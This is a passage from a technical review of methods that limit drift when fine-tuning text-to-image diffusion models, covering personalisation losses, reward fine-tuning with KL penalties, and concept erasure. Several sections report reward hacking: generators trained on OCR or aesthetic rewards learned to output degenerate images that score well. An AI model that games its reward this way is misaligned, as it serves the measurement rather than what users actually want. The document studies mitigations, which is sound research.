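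The best evidence that DCO limits side effects comes from combining LoRAs. Lee and colleagues trained one LoRA on a subject and another on an artistic style, then added both to SDXL. The two were trained separately, so combining them tests whether each leaves the rest of the model usable. Compared with plain fine-tuning, DCO raised subject fidelity from 0.386 to 0.462 and prompt fidelity from 0.430 to 0.773, while similarity to the style fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.651.

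More detailed captions also help, without any change to the loss. A caption such as "a photo of [V] dog" doesn't mention the couch the dog was sitting on, so the generator learned the two together and still drew the couch when the prompt asked for a lake. Lee and colleagues avoided this by describing the background in the caption. They used such captions for every method they compared, so DCO's advantage is in addition to this improvement.

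### Matching the frozen model's noise predictions

Ni, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis*, kept DreamBooth's generated images but changed what the model should predict on them. Write $f_\theta$ for the fine-tuned model's noise prediction and $f_0$ for the frozen model's. Their anchor loss is

$$L_{\text{cp}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_\theta(x'_t, c') - f_0(x'_t, c')\big\|^2.$$

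This amounts to a weighted KL penalty. It starts at zero and grows only as the model drifts, so it avoids the unwanted pull in the two-image example. Ni and colleagues similarly argue that the frozen model can already generate dogs, so training should not use the LoRA's limited capacity to relearn them.

The generated images act as control inputs, and the fine-tuned model is anchored to the frozen model only on these images, not on the photographs. In Ni and colleagues' example images, this preserved the dog's identity and made the pictures more realistic, but the backgrounds became less varied. They therefore added a second loss, which trains the model to predict the same noise when each number in a photograph's compressed representation is multiplied by a random factor close to 1. This loss compares the fine-tuned model with itself, not with the frozen model.

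The experiments used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, with rank-4 LoRA. Both scores are cosine similarities, and real photographs of the subjects score 0.703 for subject fidelity.

| Method | Subject fidelity (DINO) | Prompt fidelity (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.602 | 0.329 |
| Both consistency losses | 0.634 | 0.324 |
| DreamBooth with DCO | 0.638 | 0.309 |
| Both consistency losses with DCO | 0.652 | 0.310 |

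Compared with DreamBooth, the two new losses clearly improved subject fidelity and slightly reduced prompt fidelity. Adding them to DCO also improved subject fidelity, with almost no effect on prompt fidelity. This suggests that slowing the learning of the photographs does not remove the need for control inputs. But Ni and colleagues do not report separate scores for each loss, so some or all of the improvement could come from the random factors rather than the anchor.

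The two losses roughly double the computation and memory needed for training, because each photograph and each generated image goes through a model twice. Recording the frozen model's outputs in advance would not easily save time, since every training step uses fresh noise.

### Penalising distance in the weights

Control inputs showing dogs may do little to protect the generator's ability to depict snow. Kim, Park and Kim (2025) illustrate this in *Preserve and Personalize* with a small diffusion model that generates points in a plane. They trained it on five clusters, then taught it a sixth while using prior preservation for one of the original five. The model partly kept that cluster but lost the other four. A penalty on changes to the weights preserved all five better.

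Their loss for image generators is

$$\|f_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the photograph, $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_0$ the original ones. This is the same penalty as in L2-SP, so the method itself is not new. Skipping the generation of class images cut training time by more than half, and by more than 80% in one case with SDXL.

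What Kim and colleagues add is a theoretical argument for why the penalty should preserve the model's outputs. A network is Lipschitz in its weights if the change in its output is never more than a fixed multiple $K$ of the change in its weights. On this assumption, they derive a bound on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models of the form

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}) \le C\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|.$$

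However, the training loss penalises the squared distance, and the step from distance to squared distance fails for small changes. At a distance of 0.01, the squared distance is 0.0001, so the constant would have to be 100 times larger for the bound to hold. At a distance of 0.0001, it would have to be 10,000 times larger.

The argument can be repaired for samplers that add noise at each step. There, the KL divergence at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the network is Lipschitz, that squared difference is at most $K^2\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, so keeping the weights close limits how far the output distribution can move. But the bound must cover the most damaging direction of weight change, so it may be very loose for the changes that training actually makes. It is also little help in choosing $\lambda$. Kim and colleagues estimated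 the Lipschitz constant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 184, but used $\lambda = 500$ and recommend tuning it by experiment.

They tested the penalty with three versions of Stable Diffusion and three training methods. DreamBooth here means fine-tuning the whole image network, while Custom Diffusion mainly trains the layers that let the text influence the image. Each cell gives the score with the usual loss, then the score with the weight penalty.

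| Base model | Training method | Subject fidelity (DINO) | Prompt fidelity (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamBooth | 0.603 → 0.639 | 0.279 → 0.298 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Custom Diffusion | 0.557 → 0.564 | 0.315 → 0.316 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.578 → 0.604 | 0.311 → 0.298 |
| SDXL | Custom Diffusion | 0.534 → 0.549 | 0.324 → 0.325 |
| SDXL | DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.656 → 0.682 | 0.310 → 0.301 |
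| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Custom Diffusion | 0.617 → 0.627 | 0.303 → 0.296 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.604 → 0.622 | 0.310 → 0.310 |

Subject fidelity rose in all seven settings but prompt fidelity fell in three, although Kim and colleagues write that the method never improves one score at the expense of the other. In those three, the penalty may only have moved the model to a different point on the same trade-off curve. Their tests show that a larger $\lambda$ improves prompt fidelity and reduces subject fidelity, so a larger value might have avoided the drop.

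The result for full DreamBooth is more convincing because both scores rose clearly. But the improved subject score of 0.639 is still below the 0.668 that Ruiz and colleagues reported for their original method with Stable Diffusion. Differences in setup between papers can evidently matter more than the choice of loss, so only comparisons within a single paper are reliable.

### TextBoost: changing only the text encoder

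Another option is to freeze the image network and teach the new word to the text encoder. In *Boosting Text Encoder for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) train the text encoder on a single photograph of the subject. They chose the text encoder after finding that, when both networks were trained, its weights changed more relative to their size than the image network's did.

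Their method, TextBoost, relies on the order in which CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt. Each token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the embeddings of all tokens, including those before the new word. TextBoost prevents this by adding a small trainable part, similar to LoRA, to some of the encoder's layers and switching it on only from the new word onwards. If the rows of $U$ are the token vectors entering a layer with frozen weights $W$, the layer's output is

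$$\tilde U = UW + \mathrm{diag}(m)\,U W_{\text{down}} W_{\text{up}},$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for tokens before the new word and 1 for the new word and those after it. Only the two thin matrices $W_{\text{down}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are trainable here.

TextBoost therefore has no anchor loss and no $\lambda$. Tokens before the new word keep exactly their original embeddings. If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the added part can stay off, and the generator then behaves exactly as it did before training, with no language drift. Protection is weaker in prompts that use the new word. In "a photo of a [V] dog in the snow", "dog" and "snow" come after [V], so their embeddings can change.

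The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and one photograph per subject. Park and colleagues measured subject fidelity with DINOv2 and prompt fidelity with a model that answers questions about images. The last column shows how much images generated from the same prompt differ from one another. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Subject fidelity | Prompt fidelity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
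| DreamBooth | 0.587 | 0.553 | 0.164 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.589 | 0.528 | 0.190 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.632 | 0.452 | 0.136 |
| TextBoost | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.307 |
| TextBoost++ | 0.598 | 0.607 | 0.229 |

TextBoost followed prompts much better than DreamBooth and produced more varied images, with slightly lower subject fidelity. TextBoost++, which also adjusts the text embeddings separately for each layer of the image network that uses them, beat DreamBooth on all three measures. Custom Diffusion had the best subject fidelity but the worst prompt fidelity and variety, which suggests it was partly copying the photograph.

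The mask explains little of TextBoost's advantage over DreamBooth in prompt fidelity. Removing it lowered the score by only about 0.01, whereas the gap between the two methods is 0.127. Most of that gap probably comes from how little TextBoost trains, which is 0.12 million weights for 100 steps, compared with 866 million weights for DreamBooth.

Park and colleagues also compared TextBoost++ with two methods that need extensive training before they see any subject. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, TextBoost++ beat ELITE on subject fidelity (0.564 against 0.489) and prompt fidelity (0.558 against 0.430). With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it had better subject fidelity than BLIP-Diffusion (0.575 against 0.531) but worse prompt fidelity (0.577 against 0.650). Park and colleagues trained only one of SDXL's two text encoders because their tests suggested that this balanced results and computation well.

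### Coffee: naming what the generator should not learn

Sometimes the photographs all share a feature that the user doesn't want. If a person wears sunglasses in every picture, the generator may learn that sunglasses are part of that person. Lee and colleagues would describe the sunglasses in the captions. *Coffee* (Zeng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) puts the description into the loss instead.

Before training, Coffee uses the original text encoder to compute $v_0$, the embedding of the user's prompt ("person"), and $u$, the embedding of the unwanted concept ("sunglasses"). It then trains the text encoder with the usual diffusion loss plus

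$$\lambda\,\big|\cos(v, u) - \cos(v_0, u)\big|,$$

where $v$ is the prompt's current embedding and $\lambda = 1$. The added loss keeps "person" as similar to "sunglasses" as it was originally. Most of the methods above try to preserve the model's behaviour in general, whereas Coffee preserves one relation between two embeddings. The prompt's embedding can still move in any direction that leaves its angle to $u$ unchanged, which gives the encoder room to learn other features of the pictures. But it could also move towards a related idea that the user did not name.

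This approach requires the image network to be frozen. If that network could change too, it might learn to draw sunglasses in response to an unchanged embedding of "person".

Zeng and colleagues tested eight pairs of prompts and unwanted concepts, with ten training images for each. They used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to the unwanted concept. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average similarity was 0.047 before fine-tuning, 0.118 after plain fine-tuning and 0.059 with Coffee. In a separate comparison of base models, Coffee reduced the score from 0.135 to 0.055 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.130 to 0.053 on SDXL and from 0.128 to 0.058 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

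Changing the prompt after plain fine-tuning worked much less well. Asking for a person "without sunglasses", with similar wording for the other pairs, gave an average of 0.122, no better than the ordinary prompt. Negative prompting, which steers each generation step away from the unwanted concept, reduced the average only to 0.103.

These results show that Coffee can keep out a named concept, but Zeng and colleagues report neither subject fidelity nor prompt fidelity. The Inception Score, which measures image quality and variety, fell from 2.354 with plain fine-tuning to 2.154 with Coffee, though 16 images per concept are too few for a reliable score. A larger $\lambda$ made the generated images less like the training images, so some loss of subject fidelity is likely. Coffee also fails when the unwanted concept fills most of each picture. When the prompt was "animal" and every training image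 showed a tiger, the generator still learned to draw tigers.

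## Training image generators on a reward

Personalisation trains a generator on example pictures. Often a developer has no such examples but can score the generator's output. An optical character recognition (OCR) program can read the words in an image and compare them with those in the prompt. GenEval can check whether the objects and their colours, numbers and positions match the prompt. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, which were trained on people's choices between images, estimate which image people would prefer.

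Reinforcement learning can use any of these scores as its reward. Much recent work builds on a method called Flow-GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. Generate a group of images (16 or 24, for example) from one prompt, with a sampler that adds fresh noise as it goes.
2. Score each finished image.
3. Subtract the group's average score, and usually divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that the denoising steps behind above-average images become more likely, and those behind below-average images less likely.

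These steps never need the gradient of the score, so any program can supply it.

No score covers everything people want from an image, which makes reward hacking possible. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on the OCR reward alone. The model learned to put legible words into noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one run ended with the model producing plain text on flat backgrounds, with no scene.

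### The objective and its optimum

*DPOK* (2023) brought to text-to-image models the remedy that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies. A model trained purely on a reward may overfit to it and lose more of its original skill than the reward justifies, so *DPOK* adds a KL penalty. This gives the objective that DCO also starts from:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

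where $r(x)$ is the reward, $p$ and $p_0$ are the fine-tuned and frozen models' distributions over images for a given prompt, and $\alpha$ is the anchor weight. The solution takes only a few lines to derive. Define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \alpha\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \alpha\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $p_0$:

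$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p}{p_0}\Big] = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p}{p^*}\Big] = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The term $\alpha\log Z$ does not depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$. The best model is therefore $p^*$, the frozen distribution with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ and rescaled.

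Suppose the prompt describes a shop front with a name on it, and the frozen model can produce only two images. One is a realistic photograph with a spelling mistake, which gets an OCR reward of 0.6. The other is a blank wall with perfect lettering, which gets 1.0. The odds of the blank wall are initially 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.4/\alpha}$, which is about 2.7 when $\alpha = 0.4$ and about 22,000 when $\alpha = 0.04$.

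| Image | Reward | Frozen model | Optimum, α = 0.4 | Optimum, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic shop, misspelt | 0.6 | 99% | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| Blank wall, perfect text | 1.0 | 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

A realistic shop front with perfect lettering also earns a reward of 1.0, but the frozen model produces it a hundred times less often than the blank wall. Because the rewards are equal, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the blank wall stays a hundred times more likely at every $\alpha$. The penalty therefore doesn't distinguish images that exploit a flaw in the reward from good images that the frozen model rarely produced. He and colleagues use this formula to criticise the penalty for restraining images whose reward is perfectly accurate and for keeping good images rare if the frozen model rarely produced them.

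One can sample from $p^*$ without fine-tuning by generating images with the frozen model and keeping each with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\alpha}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates this known method. In the two-image example, it keeps every blank wall. It also keeps 37% of the realistic photographs when $\alpha = 0.4$, but only one in 22,000 when $\alpha = 0.04$, so at the lower value the model has to generate about 100 images for each one kept.

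### From final images to denoising steps

A diffusion model cannot easily calculate how likely it is to produce a particular image, because countless sampling paths lead to the same result. *DPOK* therefore uses an upper bound on the divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0) \;\le\; \sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(k)}\,\|\,p_0^{(k)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $p^{(k)}$ is the distribution of the output of denoising step $k$, given the noisy image the step starts from. The right-hand side equals the divergence between the two models' whole sampling paths, which is always at least as large as the divergence between their final images. For Gaussian steps, each term is the weighted squared difference, derived earlier, between the two models' predictions.

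Most later papers penalise this squared difference with a weight $\beta$, which serves the same purpose as $\alpha$. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how each method scales the rewards and adds up the steps, so the same value can give a strong penalty in one paper and a weak one in another.

The bound also changes the optimum. Some starting noises lead to high-reward images more often than others, so a model that produced $p^*$ by changing its sampling paths as little as possible would start from those noises more often. But the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian. Anil and colleagues point out that training with the path penalty is therefore biased, and that a penalty on the final images would avoid this bias.

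### Tuning the text encoder on a reward

A reward computed by a neural network does have a gradient. In *TextCraftor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used such gradients to train only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, leaving the image network frozen. They generated each image in 25 denoising steps, scored it, and passed the gradient back through the last few steps to the encoder.

This text encoder comes from CLIP, so CLIP's image encoder can help keep it from drifting. Li and colleagues add $\cos(I(x), T(c))$ to the reward, where $T(c)$ is the tuned encoder's embedding of the prompt and $I(x)$ is the frozen image encoder's embedding of the generated picture. Safe-CLIP's anchor compares the text encoder with its own frozen copy, but this term compares the prompt's embedding only with the picture's, so in principle the prompt's embedding and the picture could drift together. For example,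 a model would score well on this term if it drew the same portrait for every prompt and gave every prompt that portrait's embedding.

In the experiments, the CLIP term prevented collapse. Training on an aesthetic score alone raised that score from 5.49 to 9.35 out of 10, but the model tended to draw one particular kind of image whatever the prompt. With the CLIP term, the score rose only to 5.82, and the images still matched their prompts. Most of the apparent improvement without the term was therefore reward hacking. A version trained on several rewards together, with the CLIP term, scored higher than the original model on all of them, and people preferred its images in 72% of comparisons.

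### What the penalty protects and what it costs

The clearest evidence for using the KL penalty comes from comparing Flow-GRPO runs with and without it. Zhu and colleagues compile the results for SD3.5-M. The last three columns give scores not used in training, measured on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts.

| Training | Reward reached | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
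| None | – | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| OCR, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

The rewards are almost the same with and without the penalty, so the better quality scores do not simply come from learning less. The penalty does slow learning, though. In GenEval training by He and colleagues, the model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 after 2,000 steps without a penalty, but only to 0.81 with $\beta = 0.01$.

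They also trained the model to draw between one and nine objects and tested it on ten, which the original model almost never drew correctly. Accuracy was 28% without a penalty, 27% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 9% with $\beta = 0.04$. A strong penalty seems to prevent the model from discovering new behaviour, as they argue, but the weaker one barely reduced accuracy.

A light penalty may even improve the reward. Ping and colleagues trained the generator FLUX2-klein-base-9B on four rewards at once: GenEval2 (a harder successor to GenEval), CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. Early in training, the model hacked PickScore and HPSv2 less with $\beta = 0.001$ than without the penalty. It also finished with a higher GenEval2 score, and no other reward ended lower. Ping and colleagues suggest that the penalty balances the gradients from the different rewards. These results support using a small penalty when training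 on several rewards, but they come from training curves for one model and one sampler. Every score was also a training reward, so the results do not show whether the model kept its other abilities.

### Varying the strength from image to image

If only some rewards are misleading, penalising every image is unnecessary. GARDO (He et al.) applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious, as measured by an uncertainty score. This score is the share of the other images in the batch that an image outscores on the training reward, minus the average share it outscores on ImageReward and an aesthetic score. For example, if the training reward is OCR, an image that outscores 95% of the others on OCR but only 20% and 30% on the other two measures has an uncertainty of $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty.

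GARDO also gives a bonus to above-average images that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows the results of GenEval training. HPSv3 is a preference model that none of the runs used. The two plain runs omit the division by the standard deviation, which can magnify meaningless differences between nearly equal scores.

| Training for 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
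| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The selective penalty recovered much of the lost quality without slowing training, and the bonus recovered some more. But GARDO's HPSv3 score is still lower than the original model's, while the model trained with the ordinary penalty scored higher than the original. That model had learned less by that point, so the table does not show which method gives better images at the same GenEval score. Flow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with an ordinary penalty, so GARDO's clearest advantage is speed.

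GARDO has to compute ImageReward and the aesthetic score, but it doesn't train on them directly. GARDO also tested a reward that included them, with a weight of 0.8 for OCR and 0.1 for each of the other two, and the OCR score improved much more slowly.

Zhu and colleagues vary the strength more simply, by multiplying the anchor weight by the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An image that scores 0.2 is penalised a fifth as much as one that scores 1.0. The model can move quickly away from poor images but is held back once rewards are high, when hacking is more likely. The method needs no extra reward models, but it penalises an excellent image as strongly as a hacked one with the same score. In their experiments, it sped up training with little visible loss of quality.

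### Which version of the model to stay close to

How well a frozen generator performs depends on how it generates images. In practice most use classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, $v(c)$, and one with an empty prompt, $v(\varnothing)$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$v_{\text{guided}} = v(\varnothing) + s\,\big(v(c) - v(\varnothing)\big).$$

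With $s = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction. If one component of the velocity is 1.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, $s = 4$ gives 1.8. Guidance makes images match their prompts better but requires two predictions at every step.

Several fast training methods leave out guidance to save time. A penalty towards the unguided frozen model then pulls the fine-tuned model towards images much worse than users normally see. Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), by Zhu and colleagues, therefore anchors the model's single prediction to the frozen model's guided prediction. This loss starts above its minimum, like the outside teacher's loss in robot training, so it would train the model to produce guided predictions in a single pass even without a reward. Some of CRD's image quality may come from learning guidance rather than from preserving what the unguided model could do.

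To train on the reward, CRD uses the relation between reward and log ratio derived above. $Z$ is intractable, but it is the same for every image from one prompt, so it cancels when CRD subtracts a weighted average over the group. Training then matches differences in reward to differences in the log ratio, which CRD estimates from denoising errors, much as DCO does. The comparison model in this ratio slowly follows the model in training, because a fixed one becomes a poor comparison as training continues. The guided anchor, not this ratio, ties CRD to the original model.

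CRD reached 0.93 on GenEval and raised ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.98 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.44. Flow-GRPO with a penalty scored higher on GenEval (0.95) and ImageReward (1.03) but lower on aesthetics (5.25), and it trains more slowly. Mild guidance during image generation raised CRD's ImageReward further, to 1.05, which suggests the model had not fully learned guidance from the anchor.

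GARDO, by contrast, replaces its reference with the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. This keeps the penalty from growing large enough to block learning, but it removes the fixed limit on total drift. After 600 steps of OCR training, GARDO had an OCR score of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75. After 1,400 steps, OCR had risen to 0.96 and HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51.

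Many methods also keep the model close to the version that generated the current batch of images. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that *DPOK*, Flow-GRPO and several others share one loss whose gradient has three parts. One moves the model towards higher reward, one towards the frozen model and one towards the version that generated the batch. The last part keeps each update small, but many small updates can still move the model far from where it started.

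*Flow-DPPO* changes how training limits these updates. Flow-GRPO stops an update when the probability of a sampled denoising step has changed too much, but that change depends heavily on the random noise in the sample. Flow-DPPO instead calculates the exact KL divergence from the recent version of the model, and blocks an update only if the divergence is already too large and the update seems likely to increase it. On FLUX2-klein-base-9B, trained only on GenEval2, the two methods scored almost the same (85.1 against 84.5), but Flow-DPPO stayed much closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.00017 against 0.00077. Smaller updates do not guarantee that the model stays closer to the original, however. With a different sampler, Flow-DPPO scored 92.6 against 82.7 for the older rule, but drifted further (0.00068 against 0.00024).

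### Limiting change without a KL term

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) reports a good balance between reward and diversity with no KL term in the objective. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its prompt. Sampling takes 20 denoising steps, and training updates the model on only five of them at first, then on 10, 15 and finally all 20. While generating training images, the method also drops unpromising candidates partway through and copies promising ones, and the copies then develop differently.

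Training on only a few steps limits how much the model can change, but its behaviour at the other steps can still shift because the same network handles them all. Updating any five steps kept more diversity than updating all 20 at a similar reward. It also worked better than updating only late steps, as an earlier method did. Neupane and colleagues explain this by showing that changes to early steps affect the final image more.

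Across 45 prompts, iADD raised CLIPScore from 0.327 to 0.355, while DDPO, an earlier method with no KL penalty, reached 0.342. iADD also slightly lowered the Inception Score, from 1.351 to 1.324. On prompts about animals doing human activities, DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO, had a slightly higher CLIPScore than iADD (0.389 against 0.383) but a lower Inception Score (1.275 against 1.304). Adding iADD's techniques to this kind of training raised CLIPScore to 0.413 and gave an Inception Score of 1.294.

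These results show other useful ways to limit damage, but they do not show that a KL penalty is unnecessary. The comparison did not include *DPOK*, and a developer could add a KL penalty to iADD.

### The sampling path and the final images

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object that the usual velocity penalty discourages changes to the sampling path even if the final images keep the same distribution.

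A frozen model might turn half of all starting noises into a black image and the other half into a white one. If fine-tuning swaps the two halves, the model still produces black and white images equally often, so the KL divergence between the final distributions is zero. But the frozen and fine-tuned models move the same noisy image in opposite directions, so the velocity penalty is large.

This cannot happen if the fine-tuned model remains an accurate denoiser of its own images, because the distribution of the clean images determines the average velocity that such a denoiser predicts. Training through the sampling path does not guarantee this accuracy. Methods such as CRD, which add noise to finished images and train the model to denoise them, should come closer to preserving it, so the objection may matter less for them in practice than the example suggests.

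The proposed remedy keeps the velocity penalty and adds a reward for matching the frozen model's distribution. For an image $x$, one version of this reward is

$$r_{\text{dist}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[d(x,x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[d(x,y)\big],$$

where $d$ is a power of the distance between the images' compressed representations. It favours images that are far from the model's other images and close to the frozen model's. Suppose the frozen model produces two images equally often, 10 units apart, and the fine-tuned model now produces one of them 80% of the time. With $d$ as the plain distance, the neglected image earns $8 - 5 = 3$ and the common one $2 - 5 = -3$. If the shares return to 50%, both earn zero.

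Passaro and colleagues added this reward to RAM, a fast method that trains on noised versions of the model's own images. They compared runs when each first reached a given GenEval score. They measured drift as the FID between 64 images from the fine-tuned model and 64 from the frozen one for the same prompt. These small samples make the FID values high. They measured diversity as the average difference between images from the same prompt.

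| SD3.5-M at a GenEval score of 0.95 | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 0.155 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| RAM, β = 2, with the distribution reward | 111 | 0.200 |

The velocity penalty worked, since increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 3 reduced drift and increased diversity. But with $\beta = 4$ the model no longer reached a GenEval score of 0.95. The distribution reward improved on the best of these settings, though its advantage in drift over $\beta = 3$ was smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit was clearer at a score of 0.96, which RAM alone reached only with $\beta = 2$. There the reward cut drift from 120 to 111 and raised diversity from 0.174 to 0.196. The different versions of the reward made each training step only 3% to 9% slower. Even with the reward, diversity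 remained about a third lower than in the original model.

Anil and colleagues generate images with the frozen model, keep the best-scoring ones and fine-tune on them with the ordinary denoising loss. They prove that this selection has the same solution as maximising a reshaped reward with a KL penalty on the final images, so the method controls the final distribution without computing the penalty. In the version they recommend, the fine-tuned model handles only the early, noisy steps and the frozen model finishes the image. This improved Stable Diffusion 2's prompt-matching score by 8.8%.

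### Comparing the results, and abilities outside the reward

GARDO, CRD and the distribution reward all started from SD3.5-M and trained on GenEval or OCR, so their results are the most comparable. Even so, the original model's aesthetic score differs between evaluations (5.07 in the GARDO experiments and 5.39 in the CRD ones), so only changes from the original are worth comparing. After GenEval training, PickScore fell by 0.06 with GARDO and rose by 0.14 with CRD, but GARDO reached a slightly higher GenEval score (0.95 against 0.93). ImageReward is a poor basis for comparing them because GARDO uses it to decide which images to penalise.

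The Flow-DPPO results, even those for SD3.5-M, do not belong in this comparison. The original model scores only 12.4 out of 100 on GenEval2, compared with 0.63 out of 1 on GenEval. The iADD results use an older generator and a different reward.

Most of the "unseen" scores in these papers measure how attractive an image is or how well it matches its prompt. These scores can reveal reward hacking, but a model could still do well on them after losing a particular skill. Ping and colleagues test for forgetting with prompts from outside the training set, but when they train on several rewards, they score the resulting images with three of the models that supplied those rewards.

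The GARDO experiments include a better test, because He and colleagues measured GenEval after training on OCR, and OCR after training on GenEval. GenEval tests placing and counting objects, which is a different skill from drawing letters. OCR training without a penalty raised the OCR score to 0.92 but lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.57. A penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ kept GenEval at 0.64, but OCR reached only 0.86. GARDO reached 0.92 on OCR and 0.65 on GenEval after the same 600 steps, though GenEval fell to 0.60 by step 1,400. GenEval training without a penalty did not harm OCR, which improved slightly from 0.58 to 0.61.

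## Erasing a concept from an image generator

A developer may also want a generator to lose an ability, such as drawing a copyrighted character, a living artist's style or nudity. Removing one concept while preserving the rest is hard because the model draws related concepts with many of the same features, so a change that stops it from drawing horses can easily make its donkeys worse. A similar problem arose in Safe-CLIP, which changes CLIP's encoders, but most of the methods below change the diffusion network.

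### Redirecting one concept while holding others

Fine-tuning methods usually redirect the unwanted concept to something harmless. With $f_\theta$ and $f_0$ again standing for the fine-tuned and frozen models' noise predictions, a typical loss is

$$\|f_\theta(x_t, u) - f_0(x_t, a)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{r\in R}\|f_\theta(x_t, r) - f_0(x_t, r)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is the unwanted concept, $a$ is its destination and $R$ is a list of retained concepts. *SELECT* (2025) gives the same two parts in a more general form. The second part is a control loss, with the retained concepts as control inputs. Confusingly, many papers call $a$ the "anchor", although the second part is what anchors the model to its old behaviour.

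Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, used only the first part. It trains the model to predict $f_0(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[f_0(x_t,u) - f_0(x_t,\varnothing)]$ for the prompt $u$, which is guidance in reverse. If one component of the original model's prediction is 1.0 with an empty prompt and 1.2 with "horse", $\eta = 1$ trains the model to predict 0.8 for "horse". Nothing in this loss protects other concepts, as *CRCE* (2025) points out.

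Later methods often replace the unwanted concept with a more closely related one, so that the model has less to change. *SPEED* (2025) maps Snoopy to "dog". *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which does no training, also uses a broader category if there is an obvious one, and otherwise a clearly different member of the same category. *TILDE* (George and Murata, 2026) aims for the distribution of images closest to the frozen model's that satisfies a limit on the unwanted concept, so it needs no replacement concept. This target is much like the optimum in reward training.

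### Choosing the retained concepts

Retained lists often come from general sources, such as COCO captions, ImageNet classes or prompts written by a language model. Even a list containing only the empty prompt can help. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) erased common objects from Stable Diffusion using seven existing methods, with and without the empty prompt as a control input. Including it raised a classifier's accuracy on images of the other objects by 2 to 8 percentage points for six of the seven methods, probably because guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction at every step. But in three of those six, the erased object also reappeared more often.

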